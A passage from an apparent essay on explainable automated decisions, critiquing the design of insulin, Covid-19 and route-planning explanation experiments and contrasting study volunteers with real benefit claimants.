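The paper attributes the improvement between levels to the added detail. That is probably right in part, but everyone saw the levels in the same order and answered the same questions five times. No group stayed at the first level for all five rounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of added detail from the effect of practice.

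### From volunteers to claimants

The insulin experiments had about 15 people in each group, so an explanation had to shift the average by about one standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ) to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. A finding of "no clear difference" therefore doesn't rule out smaller effects that would matter to an agency with a million claimants. In the Covid-19 experiment, one person's answer could change the result for a scenario and format by 25 percentage points.

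The insulin explanations were also better than many real ones. Van der Waa and colleagues wrote them by hand and included only the most relevant fact, so the experiments can't show how readers cope with a decision path full of redundant tests or a rule from an inaccurate surrogate. Participants had 18 practice decisions, with the correct answer after each one. Outside the experiments, most people see a single decision about themselves and have nothing to compare it with.

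On the other hand, claimants know things that volunteers don't. Leah knew that she had earned nothing between January and June. Van der Waa and colleagues deliberately left out people with diabetes, whose knowledge varies and sometimes includes misconceptions. This made the groups easier to compare but removed the people most likely to recognise a bad dose from experience. In two of the six Covid-19 scenarios, the volunteers, like Leah, knew a fact that the program lacked. But they could trust the facts they had been given, whereas a real claimant may doubt her memory or be unable to prove it right.

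Motivation differs too. The insulin participants received €20 and their travel costs, and choosing the wrong dose did them no harm. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend a controlled setting where possible because data from online participants are plentiful but of uncertain quality. Someone paid a fixed sum for an online task can finish sooner by accepting every recommendation. A person who has lost a benefit has a strong reason to read the explanation several times, but may be anxious, short of time or afraid to challenge an official. These pressures could make them better or worse than a study participant at finding a mistake.

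The insulin, Covid-19 and route-planning experiments also do not test whether a decision seems fair to the person it affects. Someone may understand that the program compared them with a past claimant and still object to being judged by another person's case.

An agency could run a more realistic test by giving former claimants decision letters, some with a planted fault such as Robodebt's averaging step, and counting how many faults they find. It would also need to count objections to the correct letters, because a reader could catch every fault by disputing every letter, without understanding what was wrong.
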